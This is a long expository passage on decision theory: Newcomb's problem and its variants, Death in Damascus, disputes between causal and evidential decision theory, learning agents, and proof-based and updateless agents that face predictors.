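Slezak (2005) objects to Eells on different grounds in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*. If the predictor relies on a brain state that comes before the decision, the agent can still change its mind, and a reliable predictor would have foreseen that. If the relevant brain state is the decision itself, it comes too late to cause the prediction. Slezak concludes that the problem is incoherent and has no right answer. This is a serious difficulty for a predictor that is almost never wrong, but one that is right 77% of the time can rely on an earlier state and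 be wrong about some of the people who change their minds.

Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, starts from the predictor's method rather than from what agents know about themselves. The predictor must be relying on some objective cue, perhaps a gene with a "one-box" version and a "two-box" version. Suppose the agent could take a genetic test after the predictor has filled the boxes. Taking both boxes would then be rational whatever the result. Pollock concludes that the agent should take both boxes even without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 to take it.

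Eells's agent already has the information that makes its choice uninformative, whereas Pollock's agent could have had it but doesn't. Ahmed replies that this makes them different problems. The agent's choice is evidence of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so the agent can reasonably choose differently in the two cases. Neal sides with Pollock, arguing that in a similar medical case, people following EDT would pay for a test and then do the same thing whatever the result.

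The two-category example suggests a different problem for EDT. Suppose an agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay $500 to learn its category, and accepting isn't evidence of which category it is in.

| Plan | Expected payoff under EDT |
|---|---|
| Take one box without learning the category | $770,000 |
| Pay to learn the category, then take both boxes | $311,000 |
| Take both boxes without learning the category | $231,000 |

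EDT ranks paying for the information above immediately taking both boxes, although the agent would end up with the same boxes and $500 less. But it ranks taking one box without the information highest, so the agent would refuse the information even if it were free. Ahmed's reply shows that this is consistent, but it still seems a strange way to treat useful knowledge about one's own situation. Under CDT, the agent has no reason to pay for the information or to refuse it.

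Neal argues for taking both boxes using an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. The predictor fills every opaque box if most people take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Agents know only that the proportion who take one box is either 80% or 20%. An agent that considers itself typical, and initially thinks both proportions equally likely, should be 80% confident that the million is there if it takes one box, but only 20% confident if it takes both. So EDT favours taking one box. But every opaque box has the same contents, so anyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than anyone who takes one.

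The same is true on average within each category of the earlier example. People who take one box are richer overall only because more of them belong to B, and nobody can join B by taking one box. This seems a strong argument for taking both boxes when the predictor uses categories. Someone who accepts EDT can still reply that agents who don't know their category have to rely on the evidence they have.

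### Transparent boxes

In another version, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. Supporters of EDT and CDT widely agree that the agent should take both boxes, though some people who accept neither theory would take only one.

The prediction can now influence the choice, because the agent sees its result. What the agent does depends on its policy, which is its rule for what to do if it sees a full box and what to do if it sees an empty one. There are four possible policies:

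| Policy | Predictor expects one box, so the agent sees the million | Predictor expects both boxes, so the agent sees an empty box | Predictions that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Takes one (true) | Takes one (false) | 1 |
| Always take both boxes | Takes both (false) | Takes both (true) | 1 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | Takes one (true) | Takes both (true) | 2 |
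| Take both if full, one if empty | Takes both (false) | Takes one (false) | 0 |

A compliant agent follows the third policy. Either prediction would come true, so even a perfectly accurate predictor could leave the agent with $1,000,000 or with $1,000. The fourth policy is counterpredictive, and no predictor can be right about an agent that follows it. Neal therefore calls this version "not entirely coherent", although a predictor could still have a good record if few agents used the fourth policy. In the standard problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so it can only follow one of the first two policies, and exactly one prediction is always true.

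### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal doubts that any method based on categories could be almost perfect. Someone's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes back to them, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail to be right 99.99% of the time. He also assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. The real person and the simulated one would then have nearly the same thoughts, and neither could tell which one they were.

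On these assumptions, CDT favours taking one box. The simulated person chooses before the predictor fills the boxes, and their choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one

- costs the real person $1,000 if the agent is real;
- gains the real person $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation.

If the agent thinks these possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT recommends taking one box as long as the agent thinks its chance of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

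In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the same calculation and credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Neal and Aaronson. They also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It might toss a coin, simulate the agent if the coin lands tails, and fill the box at random if it lands heads. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should then give to being the simulation. Some say 1/4, because the coin lands tails half the time and the agent is then equally likely to be real or simulated. Others say 1/3, because the three possible positions (real after heads, real after tails and simulated) should count equally. CDT favours taking one box on both views, by about $249,000 if the probability is 1/4 and $333,000 if it is 1/3.

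The argument assumes that a simulated person would want the real one to have the money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post that makes the same case, admits that this may be a weak point. A simulated person who cared only about themselves would have nothing to gain, since the predictor will presumably switch them off after they choose. A selfish agent would therefore consider only the possibility of being real, and CDT would again favour taking both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care about someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially as the agent can never be sure it isn't that person.

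A reader of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory is no longer CDT if it lets a choice affect an earlier prediction. Neal replied in the comments that nothing works backwards in time, because only the simulated choice affects the prediction, and it comes first. This answers the objection but raises the question of whether the agent still faces Newcomb's problem, in which it is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that one could insist on this rule, but he thinks nearly perfect prediction would then be impossible in a true Newcomb problem. People who believe that no simulation could be conscious can also be sure that they are real. In that case, Neal would treat the simulation like prediction by category and take both boxes.

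Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea extends to predictors that don't run simulations. They look for beliefs about being a simulation under which an agent using CDT could choose the policy that EDT would have favored in advance. Such beliefs exist if the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each action. If the prediction can change abruptly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind would work.

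It is also unclear whether anyone could simulate a person this accurately. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would be accurate enough. Neal suspects that simulations of some people would often choose differently from the people themselves. An AI program running on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy, but he leaves that case aside, partly because it isn't clear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

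A predictor with imperfect simulations might run three of them and follow the majority. If the real person and all three simulations take one box with probability p, independently of each other, the real person's expected payoff is

1,000,000 × (3p²(1 − p) + p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p).

The average payoff is highest when p is about 0.99983. The real person then takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times and collects the extra $1,000, while two simulations very rarely both take two boxes and leave the opaque box empty. The average gain over always taking one box is eight cents.

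## Choices that look wrong once the agent expects them to be predicted

An agent that follows CDT can settle on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because becoming more confident that it will do so never makes taking one box look better. In some other problems, each choice looks worse the more confident the agent is of making it. The agent only needs to know that its predictor is reliable for this to happen.

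### Death in Damascus

The best-known example is in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which adapts a story that goes back to at least the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death is surprised to see him and says "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

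Gibbard and Harper suppose the man knows how Death works. Weeks in advance, Death writes a city in an appointment book, based on highly reliable predictions of where the man will be. The man will die if he is in that city tomorrow and survive if he is in the other one.

Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Let x be his credence (his degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that he will be in Damascus. The probability that his appointment is in Damascus is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. His choice can't change what is in the book, so under CDT his chance of surviving is

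- 0.9 − 0.8x in Damascus;
- 0.1 + 0.8x in Aleppo.

If he is sure he will stay in Damascus (x = 1), his chance of surviving is 10% there and 90% in the other city, so he should leave. If he is sure he will leave (x = 0), the chances are reversed, so he should stay. Either way, once he decides, he has a reason to change his mind. The cities look equally good only at x = 0.5, when he has a 50% chance of surviving in each.

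Under EDT, his chance of surviving is 10% given either choice, so he is indifferent from the start. If he follows CDT, he can also work out that his chance is only 10% whichever city he ends up in. But when x = 0.5, CDT gives each city a 50% chance of survival, because it ignores the evidence that going there would give him about the appointment.

The online article *death in damascus* describes how someone could profit from this gap. Suppose the man has to choose a city and, in the same decision, whether to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. Under CDT, at least one city always seems to offer a 50% chance of survival or better, so the ticket looks worth at least $5.50 there. If Death is never wrong, the man will think the ticket worthless as soon as he has chosen, and will sell it back for a cent. With a 90% predictor, he would still value it at $1.10, so the seller would have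 to charge more than that to profit. The trick depends on combining the two choices, because if he considered the ticket separately, he would use his overall chance of surviving and refuse to buy it.

### Deliberation that ends in a tie

In the 1980s the philosopher Brian Skyrms began to model deliberation as a process in which an agent's evaluation of its options changes its beliefs about what it will do, and those beliefs change the evaluation. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) describes the usual requirement that the agent become more confident of doing whatever looks better than its present expectation.

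Suppose the man starts 90% sure that he will stay in Damascus. At each step, he shifts this credence toward the city that looks safer, by the difference between his chances of survival in the two cities.

| Step | Credence in Damascus | Survival in Damascus | Survival in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18% | 82% |
| 2 | 26% | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 64% | 38% | 62% |
| 4 | 41% | 57% | 43% |

The swings get smaller, and his credence approaches 50%. If he moved his credence by half the difference each time, it would reach 50% without overshooting. If he moved it by one and a quarter times the difference, it would alternate between 90% and 10% forever. The newspaper's repeated corrections to its election forecast could also keep swinging without settling.

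The resting point can differ from 50%. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) suppose that the man values his life at $1,000, that going to Aleppo costs $1 and that Death is never wrong. If he is 90% sure of staying, staying is worth $100 and leaving $899. The two are worth the same at the resting point, where he is 50.05% sure of staying.

Philosophers disagree about whether he has to reach this resting point before he acts. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. A man who is sure he will go to Aleppo can foresee regretting it. According to Armendt, Arntzenius concludes that a rational person is always at the resting point, and treats acting with the credences held there as a random choice with the same odds. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many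 such cases this relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility.

James Joyce, another defender of CDT, thinks that people should use all the relevant information they can get without giving anything up before they act. Each new evaluation of the options is such information, so the man should keep deliberating until nothing changes. The options are then tied, and he may pick either.

Armendt replies that CDT requires neither of these things. It evaluates the options by what the agent believes at the time, so a man who runs out of time to deliberate while 90% sure he will stay should leave. This seems right for people whose thinking takes time. Armendt advises anyone who recognises such a problem to "just pick", since careful deliberation would end in a tie.

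Armendt uses the same reasoning to answer Andy Egan's objection to causal decision theory (CDT). Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She thinks her aim is good, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Egan says it would be irrational to shoot, yet CDT recommends it given her initial beliefs. Armendt points out that once Mary leans towards shooting, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and CDT then recommends not shooting. But leaning towards not shooting is evidence that she would hit, so CDT recommends shooting again, and the cycle continues. He thinks Egan's intuition comes from stopping after one step. This answers the charge that CDT simply tells her to shoot, but if she deliberates until the options are tied, CDT still permits shooting, which Egan would presumably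 also reject.

Deliberation can also affect what an EDT agent does. Skyrms modelled an agent in Newcomb's problem whose choice gives it less evidence about the opaque box as it becomes surer what it will do. This agent can get stuck when it is almost sure it will take one box, because the two options then look equally good. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it should keep deliberating, since its choice is still correlated with what is in the box. If it expects this correlation to disappear by the end of deliberation, it will become sure it will take both boxes. But an agent that doesn't know which category Neal's predictor has put it in has no reason to expect the correlation to disappear.

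### A coin that Death can't predict

In a 2014 paper, "Dicing with Death", Arif Ahmed gave the man a third option. For a small fee, he can flip a coin to choose the city, and Death can't predict how it will land. Under EDT, the coin raises his chance of surviving from 10% to 50%, so if he values his life at $1,000, he should pay any fee below $400.

Under CDT, he should never pay to use the coin. Whatever he believes about the appointment, his chances of surviving in the two cities add up to 100%, so at least one city gives him a chance of 50% or more. The coin gives him exactly 50%, and he also has to pay the fee.

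Lu (2018) defends CDT in *On Dicing with Death* and remarks that Ahmed's story, like many alleged counterexamples, gives an adversary fantastic predictive power. But Ahmed's argument also works with a weaker predictor. If Death were right only 60% of the time, EDT would still favour paying up to $100, and CDT would still favour paying nothing.

A man who is undecided between the cities must break the tie, perhaps by tossing a mental coin. If Death can't predict the mental toss either, the man doesn't need to buy a coin. Soares and Levinstein assume that Death can predict it, because it only seems random to the man. An online reply to Ahmed, also called *Dicing with death*, compares the possibilities. The table gives the average result if survival is worth 10, death 0, the fee is d, and Death's predictions are always right when he can make them.

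| What Death can predict | Man who follows CDT | Man who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how he breaks a tie | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how he breaks a tie | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases. Ahmed's argument concerns the third, and the reply claims that CDT doesn't really recommend being undecided there. An undecided man can be sure that Death will foresee how he breaks the tie, so any definite choice looks better to him than staying undecided. But he can't settle on either city, because once he is sure he will go to one, he expects Death there and prefers the other. If he is sure he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and saves the fee, so he can't settle on tossing it either.

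The reply admits that this is awkward, but argues that Ahmed's intuition is less clear than it seems. If using the coin meant losing both arms, a man who was sure he would toss it might well think he would do better to go straight to Aleppo. The reply suggests that CDT may give no recommendation in this case, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options, of which tossing the coin is the best. This concedes a good deal to Ahmed, since CDT alone would then not reach the answer he thinks is obvious. Soares and Levinstein would replace CDT with a theory in which agents consider what would happen if their decision procedure, which Death has in effect worked out in advance, gave a different result.

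### Credences about one's own choice

These CDT calculations all assume that the man has a credence x about his own choice. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied that a deliberating agent can use such a credence, as Gaifman (1999) explains in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*. Levi argued that people can't know what they will choose while they are still deliberating, because knowing would end the deliberation. Spohn went further and said they shouldn't assign any probabilities to their own choices.

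Spohn also observed that people can maximise expected utility without such probabilities if they use the probability of each outcome given each act. This is true of EDT, under which the man's chance of surviving is 10% whatever x is, but not of CDT here, because both of its figures depend on x.

Alan Hájek, Wlodek Rabinowicz and others think that people can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. Similarly, in Ismael's example, a computer has to report what answer it is about to display, and any answer will be correct. But this freedom doesn't help the man in Damascus, because whichever city he believes he will go to, he has a reason to go to the other.

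A ban on such credences also restricts what else an agent can believe. Suppose the man thinks there is a 58% chance that his appointment is in Damascus, and accepts that Death's predictions are right 90% of the time. If x is his credence that he will go to Damascus, then 0.1 + 0.8x = 0.58, so x must be 0.6. To avoid having a credence about his choice, he would have to give up his credence about the appointment or stop treating his choice as evidence about it. Gaifman proves a general inequality with a similar consequence, and proposes that agents should treat their choices as independent of anything those choices have no bearing on.

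### Gaifman's ban on self-reference

Gaifman bases his proposal on a comparison with the liar paradox, in which a sentence states that it is false. In his version, Adam can take either one box with $10 in it or two such boxes. Mr Z, who is completely trustworthy and reasons perfectly, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. If Adam takes one box to get the bonus, he is acting rationally, so he won't get it. The same is true if he takes both boxes for that reason. If he gives up on the bonus and takes both boxes for the $20, taking one box would have been irrational and would have earned him $110.

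In another example, the agent hears the prediction. Eve is inclined to lend money to Clive. Cassandra warns her that he won't pay it back, and also predicts that she will lend it anyway. Eve follows the advice of anyone whose predictions have been right at least 80% of the time, and otherwise follows her own inclination. Seven of Cassandra's eight earlier predictions were right.

- If Eve lends the money, Cassandra has been right eight times out of nine (89%), so Eve should have followed her advice.
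- If Eve refuses, Cassandra has been right only seven times out of nine (78%), so Eve should have followed her heart.

Under Gaifman's acyclicity principle, the reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options but not to the act of choosing between them. Adam should therefore ignore the bonus and take the $20. Eve should ignore the second prediction while she deliberates. That leaves Cassandra with seven out of eight (87.5%), so Eve should refuse the loan.

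He makes an exception for signalling, where people choose something partly so that someone else will know they chose it. For example, someone might meet a friend at the airport to show affection, although the friend doesn't need help. He also allows people to rely on some predictions of what they will do. If Eve has decided to take whichever option scores higher in a long calculation, and a friend who calculates faster tells her which it will be, she can take it without finishing the calculation.

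In Death in Damascus, Gaifman's principle would stop the oscillation. If the man judges that his choice has no bearing on the appointment, he must treat the two as independent. Starting from a 58% chance that the appointment is in Damascus, he goes to Aleppo and has no reason to reconsider, but he has to ignore his evidence that Death will probably be there too. If he judges that his choice does have a bearing, he can reason as EDT recommends. Gaifman says that causation may not settle which judgement is right in a case like Newcomb's problem, so the principle doesn't resolve the disagreement between EDT and CDT.

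### Agents that learn from their results

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a simpler example of a self-defeating choice, in which a program has two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the program, when run on this problem, chooses the first option, and otherwise pays nothing.

Suppose the program doesn't randomise, always takes the better option and can work out every logical consequence of what it knows. If it is going to take the first option, the second is worth 1, so it should take the second instead. If it is going to take the second, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the first. Either choice contradicts the assumption that it always takes the better option, so no such program can exist.

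They solve this by dropping the assumption that the program can work out everything, and having it learn from a long series of such choices. The program considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. It must keep testing any hypothesis that continues to predict a higher reward than the program itself expects, and can reject one only if the tests show that its predictions are too high. The program also mustn't overestimate its own rewards on average.

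The hypothesis "take the first option and get 1/2" is correct every time the program tests it, so the program eventually has to expect at least 1/2. When the program tests "take the second option and get 1", it always gets 0. The program can therefore meet its expectations only by taking the first option almost every time. The contradiction came from having to work out what the second option would have yielded if the program had chosen differently, and the program never has to do this.

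Other learning methods can fail to settle. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. The rewards depend both on the action the agent takes and on its policy, which here means the probabilities with which it chooses each action. In one of their examples, a self-driving car never takes risks, so other drivers learn to cut in front of it more often.

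Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it uses is a best action given the policy itself. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one under any given policy, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5 per round, whereas always taking one box would earn 10.

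In one version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and Death knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of each random choice. Choosing each city with equal probability is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, scoring 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner, a common kind, takes the action that looks best except in a small and shrinking proportion of random trials, so it can never settle on even odds. While it mostly goes to Damascus, Death is usually there, and the learner's occasional trips to Aleppo turn out better. It then switches to Aleppo until the same thing happens there. If 1% of its choices go to the other city, it scores only about 0.2 per round, because it is so easy to predict at any given time.

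"Softmax" learners do better because they choose actions with higher estimated values more often, and become more decisive only gradually. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably settled on this policy if they became decisive slowly enough.

But this doesn't work in every problem. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to this policy, its rewards tend to push it away. Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the learner's policy never settles. The same may be true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, if a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth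 −10. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between moves, and stayed with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues haven't been able to prove that it never settles.

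## Agents that can simulate their predictor

In a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has more computing power than its predictor. The extra power costs the agent $999,000, though one might expect it to help. Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, thought of the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev published it online in 2011.

The boxes and payoffs are the same as in the standard Newcomb's problem. The predictor knows how the agent makes decisions but isn't powerful enough to simulate it step by step. The agent knows the predictor's program and can run all of it before choosing.

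1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. It now regards the contents as settled, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.
3. The predictor can't repeat the agent's simulation, but it can work out that the agent will run one and then take both boxes whatever the result. So it leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent leaves with $1,000. The prediction and the agent's simulation of it were both correct. An EDT agent too weak to run the simulation would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

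Unlike Scriven's avoider, this agent does not want to prove the predictor wrong, so the agent and the predictor can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson showed that this is impossible for an avoider and its predictor. After the simulation, the agent is in the same position as one that faces transparent boxes, except that it worked out the contents itself. It would have been better off not running the simulation.

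### Predicting by proof

The phrase "knows how the agent makes decisions" is vague. In a more precise version, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs in a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving other statements from them. A program can find out what follows from the axioms by checking all possible proofs, shortest first.

Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms about whole numbers, and it can describe what computer programs do because numbers can encode programs. ZFC is the set theory that mathematicians usually use as a foundation for the rest of mathematics. It proves everything PA proves. It also proves that PA is sound, meaning that PA never proves anything false about whole numbers, which PA can't prove about itself.

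The agent first looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it looks for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It makes the first choice for which it finds a proof, and takes both boxes if it never finds one. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box.

In the first case, the agent uses ZFC but can check proofs only up to a certain length, while the predictor uses PA and has no limit on how long it can search.

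1. The agent's search is limited, so it always finishes. A complete record of a finished run amounts to a proof in PA of what the program did. So if the agent takes one box, PA can prove it.
2. ZFC can prove that PA is sound. So if PA proves that the agent takes one box, the agent does.
3. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will be right about it, and that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.
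4. It can't find a proof that either choice leads to $1,001,000. If it did, it would make that choice, the predictor would foresee it, and the agent would get a different amount. ZFC would then have proved something false.

So the agent takes one box and finds the million. It never learns the prediction by simulating the predictor, because the predictor's search may be far too long for the agent to reproduce.

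In the second case, the two exchange systems. The predictor now uses ZFC with a limit on length, and the agent uses PA with no limit. (To go through infinitely many proofs and conclude that none works, the agent would need an imaginary device like one that solves the halting problem.)

1. The predictor's search is limited, so the agent can write out its whole run and prove what it does.
2. If the opaque box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is $1,000, which also comes from taking both.
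3. This argument is short, and ZFC can carry it out because it can rule out a false proof in PA that would mislead the agent. So the predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

| Agent | Predictor | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | Both boxes | $1,000 |

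The agent in the second case can't prove that it will take both boxes, although the predictor can. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why such agents can't prove that they will reject an option. A proof that the agent won't take one box would also let it prove that taking one box leads to $1,001,000, because anything follows from a false assumption. The agent would then take one box, and PA would have proved something false. The predictor therefore knows more about the agent's choice than the agent does, despite having much less computing power.

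One could argue that this agent is right to take both boxes. PA can't prove that ZFC is sound, so the agent has no reason to think the predictor would have been right if the agent had taken one box. All it can prove about taking one box is that it would get nothing. But a program with the single instruction "take one box" would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor.

The agent might do better if it treated ZFC as probably sound, but nobody seems to have proved that this works. An agent that is nearly certain to take one box has to work out what to believe if it takes both. It might conclude that the predictor used faulty axioms to "prove" that the agent would take one box. The opaque box would then be full, so taking both would look better. The method seems to work only if the agent doesn't trust itself too much.

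Proofs can also help two programs predict each other when simulation would never end. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates only if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which says that if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here, S is "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. PA can prove this implication, so it can also prove S.

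Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but two FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists finding the minimum limit as an open problem.

### Choosing a policy before learning anything

The agents that search for proofs follow a simple form of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. It also treats its choice as the output of a program and considers every place that program runs, including inside a predictor.

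*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an agent that follows UDT pays.

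Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the agent gains by being predictable. A blackmailer who can predict the agent perfectly has a computer virus that, if released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only if the agent is very likely to pay. An agent that follows CDT pays once the virus is out, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so the blackmailer releases it. If the agent instead has a policy of refusing, the blackmailer predicts this and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

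Dai's first version of UDT chose one action at a time, which can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so and presses again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. An agent that is more than two-thirds sure that it presses red the other time will press red this time too. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once and presses green both times.

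But Drescher intended his problem as a difficulty for UDT itself. In the blackmail and coin examples, the agent learns something from outside and can ask what it would have chosen before learning it. An agent that simulates its predictor instead derives the prediction from the predictor's program, which it knew from the start. If it knows everything that follows from what it knows, it was never ignorant of the prediction, so it can't ask what it would have chosen before knowing it.

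### A game in which it pays to be simulated

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a human and an agent that follows UDT. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it is a very good predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so, because $1 is the most it can get.

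Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. They credit the game to Slepnev, but a commenter on Chris Leong's 2018 post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* couldn't find it in the work they cite. The commenter claims to have been the first to use the game as a hard case for UDT.

The agent could adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever its simulation shows. A human who understood this would write 5 too, and each would get $5. But if the human wrote 9 regardless, both would get nothing. If a fraction q of opponents understand the policy and the rest write 9, the agent earns $5 × q on average. An agent that always gives way earns $1, so the policy is better if more than one opponent in five understands it. This reasoning could be dangerous if both players follow it, since each may try to commit to a high number before finding out what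 the other has done.

### Stopping in time

If the agent in Drescher's problem loses because it thinks too long, it could try to think less. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent for at most N steps and assumes the agent will take both boxes if the simulation hasn't finished by then. The agent could prove that any decision based on a very long proof comes too late to earn the million, and ignore such proofs.

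This works only if a short enough proof exists and the agent can find it in time. Suppose N is 873,142, which has no obvious pattern and takes 20 digits to write in binary. A proof about the predictor has to describe the predictor, including N, so it will have at least 20 digits unless there is a shorter way to specify N. An agent that checks every binary string in order of length would have to check 1,048,574 shorter strings first, so it will run out of steps before it reaches any proof that is long enough. A larger N doesn't help if it has no short description, because the number of strings to check grows as fast as N does. The method can succeed if N is enormous but easy to describe, such as a tall tower of powers of ten.

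The agent could also treat thinking as an action with consequences. If it faces the problem many times, it may notice that the opaque box tends to be full when it chooses one box without running programs that need a lot of computation. It can then learn to avoid running such programs. But the agent needs repeated experience to learn this, and it must be able to imagine its own calculations affecting what happens.

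### Learning what calculations will show

A limited agent may be uncertain about the result of a calculation even if the result follows from what it already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as a claim about what a slow program will output, and refines these probabilities over time. Levine compares the probabilities to share prices. A slow process keeps proving new theorems, and traders bet on statements that remain unproved. The algorithm sets its prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while taking limited risk.

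Using such probabilities in the obvious way doesn't solve Drescher's problem. The online post *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent that faces the problem repeatedly and usually makes the choice it expects will earn more. It occasionally tries the other choice as an experiment, and the weaker predictor can't foresee when.

Suppose the agent begins by taking one box. The predictor learns to expect this and fills the opaque box. On the rare rounds when the agent experiments by taking both boxes, it gets $1,001,000. It infers that taking both is worth $1,000 more and does so increasingly often, until the predictor expects it and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then gets $1,000 a round, and nothing when it experiments with taking only the opaque box, so it keeps taking both.

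Abram Demski proposes a way round this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to what it finds. Suppose the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps and then continues to a billion, while the predictor has a million steps. The predictor has time to work out the agent's policy. After 1,000 steps the agent can't yet tell what this predictor will do, but it may have learned that predictors with a million steps usually get such policies right. If so, it chooses a policy of taking one box. Simulating the predictor later does no harm, because the policy already settles what the agent will do.

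The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box:

- If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can take both boxes at random almost 5% of the time. It will get nearly $1,000,050 on average.
- If the amount in the box is $1,000,000 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent will take one box, the agent does best by always taking one.

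Demski calls this method "just a dirty trick", because it works only if the agent chooses its policy at the right time. If it chooses too early, its probabilities are too chaotic to be useful, and if it chooses too late, it already knows the prediction. He offers no principle for finding the right moment. The same difficulty arises in counterfactual mugging if the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, since the agent will pay only if it chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit. *Predictable Exploration*, another online post, suggests adding more stages, in which the agent decides how to decide how to decide. But one would still have to specify the earliest stage that the agent can trust with any power.

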